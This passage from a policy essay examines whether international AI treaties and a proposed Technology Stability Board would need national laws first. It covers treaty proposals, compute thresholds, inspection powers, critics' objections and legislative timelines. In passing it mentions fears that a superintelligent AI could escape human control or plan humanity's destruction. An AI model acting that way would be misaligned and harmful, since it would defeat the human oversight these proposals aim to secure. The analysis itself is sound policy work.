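3. Each country's regulator makes the banks on the list hold extra capital.

A Technology Stability Board could copy the second step fairly easily by ranking AI models by risk. But few of its members outside the EU could make developers provide the data or add safeguards to the riskiest models.

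Solomon's board would evaluate individual models, whereas the FSB leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors. To get access to the models, the board would need either an agreement with each developer or a national law. Its purpose isn't settled either. paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026) describes it as a board "to regulate AI", which would require much more legal authority than testing.

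National regulators' powers can give force to the FSB's advice on AI. In June 2026 the FSB asked for comments on 12 proposed practices for financial firms that adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). It has also warned the G20 about the cyber risks of frontier AI, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. Neither document is binding, but a bank supervisor who accepts the advice can demand to see how a bank uses AI. Most AI safety institutes have no such power over the companies that build the models.

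The board's likely members would have few common rules to coordinate. In the G7, France, Germany and Italy share the EU's AI Act. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for developers, and Britain has been considering a frontier AI bill since 2024. In the US, only some states have frontier AI laws, and President Trump has rejected global control of AI. Canada's general AI bill lapsed in January 2025. When reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots, and to C$150 million for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Neither the legislation nor the funding would give Canada the power to test an American company's model before release.

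Every G7 country already takes part in the network of institutes, directly or through the EU. A board of ministers would have more political weight than the network, and might persuade some developers to give access to unreleased models. It could also give governments a reason to pass testing laws, much as the Bonn summit helped leaders adopt stalled measures. Until governments pass those laws, the board would depend on developers' goodwill for most of its access, as the network does now.

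## Would an AI treaty need national law first?

In a treaty, countries could promise international inspectors access to AI models, which safety institutes now have to request from developers. Each member country would still need a national law to make its companies grant that access. The main proposals for an AI treaty all depend on such laws, but none requires them to be in place before negotiations begin.

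### What each proposal asks of national law

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. They would write these limits into their own law. After a lead time, a country might need such a law to keep its own certificate, so a government that did not apply these limits to an uncertified country would put its own trade at risk.

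A country needs rules for AI developers before anyone can certify those rules. But Trager and colleagues want governments to settle the structure of the regime within six months of a summit, far too soon for most legislatures to write such rules. The certifying organisation could therefore exist before many of the laws it would check. It could also monitor firms for countries that lack inspectors, although those countries would still need a law to let its staff in.

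Belfield's agency, modelled on the IAEA, would likewise monitor national regimes, which might require a company to get approval before a large training run, or a data centre to report how customers use its chips. Under a companion agreement, a country without a certified regime could not import advanced chips, which would give governments a new reason to legislate.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that applies above a set amount of computing power. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. Most institutes have no such power, so their governments would have to legislate before the network could order a pause. Those laws would be hard to write because, as Scholefield and colleagues note,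 Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the non-profits CeSIA and The Future Society, puts the treaty first. In September 2025 it asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. National governments would then turn the agreement into domestic law, with licences, audits and penalties.

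With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. The campaign had also hoped for a smaller step by then, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers opening them. The September call by 21 countries came close to the second but did not open negotiations. The campaign reports that participants in its workshops kept identifying the same six areas of risk, but people who attend such workshops probably agree more than governments do. It also cites the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning as a precedent, though diplomats settled for that declaration after failing to agree on a treaty.

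The most detailed text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and create an International Superintelligence Agency. Each party would have 120 days from entry into force to move its large clusters of AI chips to declared sites and send the agency a register of them. Each party would also have to assign a domestic agency to deter banned research and pass any statutes that domestic agency needed to impose penalties.

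The drafters say they are not well versed in international law, and the text has no article on ratification or entry into force. In a separate proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the US and China but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

| Proposal | National law it needs | When |
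|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Rules for developers, then limits on trade with uncertified countries | Before a country gets its certificate; trade limits possibly later |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Rules tied to computing power | Before the agency can certify a country |
| Conditional safety treaty | A duty to accept audits and orders to pause | Before the first compulsory audit |
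| Red lines | Licences, audits and penalties | After the agreement |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | A ban on large training runs, a chip register, a research regulator | Mostly by entry into force or within 120 days of it |

### One training run, from the treaty to the company

Suppose a company in Seattle plans to train a model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 4 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs about 6 × 20 billion × 4 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, parties must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 before it starts. If the US had joined, the duty would reach the company in stages:

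1. The treaty obliges the US government to report the run to the international agency, with all the training code.
2. Congress passes a law that makes developers report such runs to a federal agency, sets a penalty, and lets officials pass a company's code to a foreign body.
3. The federal agency writes the detailed rules, including how to count operations. The treaty counts either the actual total or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.
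4. The company files its report, and the government forwards it. If the international agency does not reply within 30 days, the company may start, unless the agency has asked for more time.
5. During training, the international agency may request copies of the unfinished model and order a pause. American officials need a legal power to enforce that order.

Existing laws would be little help. The Seattle run would have to be about 20 times larger to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 200 times larger to fall under California's frontier AI law. Every model that the Californian law covers took at least a hundred times more computing power than the draft treaty would allow. If Congress copied California's law for the whole country, it would still have passed very little of what this treaty requires. According to Scholefield and colleagues, proposals for international agreements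 generally set lower thresholds than national laws do, some as low as 10^21 operations.

A president who had joined an AI treaty might not need a new law to carry out all of it. The president could try to reuse the Defense Production Act, the Cold War statute behind President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report to the government. But that statute would be a weak basis for sending a company's code abroad or admitting foreign inspectors.

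The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Together, 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. They would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. So someone with an unregistered cluster could hide a run that should have been reported, but would struggle to hide a banned one.

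### Before talks, before ratification and before inspection

A government can negotiate a treaty without first passing a statute, but it needs authority from its leaders, and it needs experts who can tell whether a proposed threshold makes sense. Governments negotiated the bans on gas shells and biological weapons without a statute, and the industrial inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention went well beyond any national law of the time.

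Before it ratifies a treaty, a government needs to be fairly sure that its legislature will pass the implementing law. In the US, two thirds of the Senate must also approve the treaty. Deadlines in the treaty can force a country to legislate by the time it ratifies. The US passed its chemical weapons law about 18 months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. If it took as long to legislate under the draft AI treaty, its chip register would be more than a year late. A careful government would follow Australia, which wrote its chemical weapons law from the finished treaty text, years before the treaty took effect.

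Inspections are the part of the treaty that most needs national law. The draft treaty gives a party 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and an official who first has to ask parliament for a power of entry cannot meet that deadline. The country also needs people who understand what the inspectors are looking at. ICAO's audits suggest that governments find having such people harder than passing the law.

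### Would national law remove the obstacles?

Critics of AI treaties mostly point to obstacles other than a lack of national law. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that governments make such agreements in reaction to events, once their political incentives align. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted an arms race only when Britain could no longer afford it and the US had little need for more ships. In Leicht's view, the US wants nothing from other countries on AI regulation because it can deal with most problems at home and has no regulatory standard of its own to export. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is for. The EU began its AI Act as a technical measure and nearly abandoned it when AI became an important political issue.

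A federal law would remove one of these obstacles, since the US would then have a standard to export, and American companies would want foreign rivals to follow it too. But it wouldn't stop priorities from changing. The AI Act is itself a domestic law, so the example shows that regulating at home first runs into the same problem.

Leicht recommends keeping narrow proposals "in the drawer" for leaders to use in a crisis. This fits the historical cases, in which disasters mostly sped up whatever governments were already equipped to do. It is also a reason to pass some national law early, because a leader at an emergency summit can promise inspections more credibly if inspectors already have a legal right to enter data centres. However, the approach relies on a crisis bad enough to move governments but mild enough to leave them time to act. People who expect a superintelligent AI to escape human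 control doubt that such a crisis would come first.

Chatham House, a London think tank, also expects durable rules only after a crisis. It says enforceable agreements are politically untenable for the US and China at present. The US can regulate its industry at home if it chooses, so it has no incentive to do so through a treaty. China cannot let outsiders see confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training processes.

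National law would not overcome China's objection, which is to foreign access. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. A different treaty design might help. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, national regulators would deal with companies while an international body checked the regulators, partly to keep secrets from spreading. But the less foreign inspectors see, the more they have to rely on each country's regulator. A treaty that China could accept would therefore probably need stronger national law than one with intrusive inspections.

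The September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington fits Chatham House's assessment. Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In mid-November they were still developing the channel and planned to exchange testing practices (*U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, EconoTimes, 2026).

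Washington and Beijing did not need new laws to agree on a hotline. But Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law requiring developers to report them. Such a law would make the agreement more useful.

The physicist Steven Koonin thinks nobody could enforce a broad treaty. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. He argues that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and a company that disliked its national supervisor could move abroad.

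The training run in his example would be easier to detect than it sounds. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and finishing within 90 days would require more than 800 H100 chips running at full speed. The firm that rents out the chips knows who the customer is, and a national law could require it to report large orders. Inspectors could then compare those reports with the developer's own, much as chemical inspectors compare a plant's records with its declaration.

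National law would therefore make it harder for private companies to cheat. It would not stop a government from hiding its own data centres, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. Fixed limits on computing power will also become less effective as developers learn to train capable models with less of it. Koonin has a strong case on both points.

Koonin adds that a treaty would be hard to sustain because so many people benefit from AI, from cancer patients to farmers. Any strict national law would face opposition for the same reason. If such a law lasted a few years, foreign governments could be more confident that the US would keep a similar international commitment. For now, he recommends transparency rules for American laboratories and agreements on a few narrow dangers, such as AI that designs biological weapons, without requiring either to come first.

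A constitutional objection gives more support to those who want national law first. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, warn that limits on what AI systems can do might also limit speech, which the First Amendment protects in the US. Negotiators cannot settle whether such limits are constitutional. If Congress passed them and American courts upheld them, other governments would know that the US could keep at least that part of a treaty. Nothing Congress did would resolve McBride and Thierer's broader complaint that authoritarian states would sign a treaty and then cheat.

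### Ways to avoid waiting

Governments can negotiate and legislate at the same time. Britain did this with aviation in 1919, and European officials did it with the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. The drafters can then correct each other's definitions before either text is final. But if the legislature finishes first, its negotiators may have little room to compromise.

A country could also pass a law that takes effect only when others act. In the two-state example, suppose State A's law takes effect automatically once State B regulates. B can no longer get 4 by letting A regulate alone. It gets 1 if it does nothing and 3 if it regulates, so it regulates. A's law then takes effect, and the two states have solved their problem without a treaty.

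This works only if B believes that A will keep its law. Once B has regulated, A could get 4 by repealing its own law, so B would want a condition in its law too. If each law takes effect only when the other is in force, neither might ever take effect. Each should instead depend on the other country having passed a matching law, and both should start on the same day.

Somebody also has to decide whether the other country's law matches. In 2007, EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 30 percent instead of 20 percent by 2020 if other developed countries made comparable commitments. They never agreed that the condition had been met. For AI, a US official would have to judge whether China was enforcing its rules inside its laboratories, which brings back much of Koonin's verification problem.

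Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law depends on other countries in this way. Trager and colleagues' proposed trade limits come closest, since a member would open or close its market to each country according to that country's certificate.

A legislature can also regulate at home and order the government to seek agreement abroad, as Congress did for bank capital in 1983. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill of this kind, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke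 the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds export controls as another way to stop its development abroad. The American ban and pause would not depend on either measure. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Making the pause conditional on such an agreement would address their objection, but it would also let American companies continue for as long as China refused to stop.

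Passing this bill first could make a treaty harder to write, because the bill defines superintelligence more broadly than the draft treaty does. The bill includes systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, while the draft treaty covers only AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If Congress enacted the broader definition, American negotiators would have to persuade other countries to accept it, or ask Congress to accept a treaty that permitted systems that American law banned.

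The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". The new Democratic Congress could take up another version in January, but President Trump could veto it. Even a law that orders him to seek agreements cannot make him negotiate enthusiastically.

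### How long would it take?

In the six historical cases where national law came first, the first operative international rule followed the first law in a major state by between 8 years, for data protection, and 47 years, for opium. The median was 11 years. If an agreement on frontier AI came 11 years after the EU's 2025 duties for the largest models, it would arrive in 2036.

Governments weren't negotiating for much of that time, and they could move quickly once they wanted a deal. Britain and the US settled their common capital rule in three months of meetings, diplomats wrote the Paris aviation convention in seven months, and the Montreal Protocol took effect 16 months after governments agreed on it. Arms control between rivals is a less encouraging comparison. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks and another three years to enter into force, according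 to the annotations to the draft treaty on superintelligence.

AI developers move faster than any of these negotiators. ChatGPT came out only four years ago. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within about a week of their leaders' calls to "pace the frontier", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Suppose Congress needs two years to pass a law, negotiators need two years to write a treaty, and the treaty takes another 16 months to enter into force. Done one after another, these steps would take five years and four months. If Congress and the negotiators worked at the same time, the total would be three years and four months. Both schedules are guesses, but waiting for the law before starting talks would clearly cause a long delay.

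Even a treaty concluded quickly could contain outdated computing thresholds by the time it took effect. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think governments should revise these thresholds as often as every couple of months. In an emergency, the draft treaty lets the head of its agency change them immediately for 30 days, after which the agency's Executive Council must approve the change. This would not help if each country had fixed the old threshold in a statute. National laws would need either to let a regulator update the threshold or to adopt the treaty's current one automatically. In the 1920s, American lawyers raised doubts about giving a foreign commission such power over aviation rules, and they would probably raise them again.
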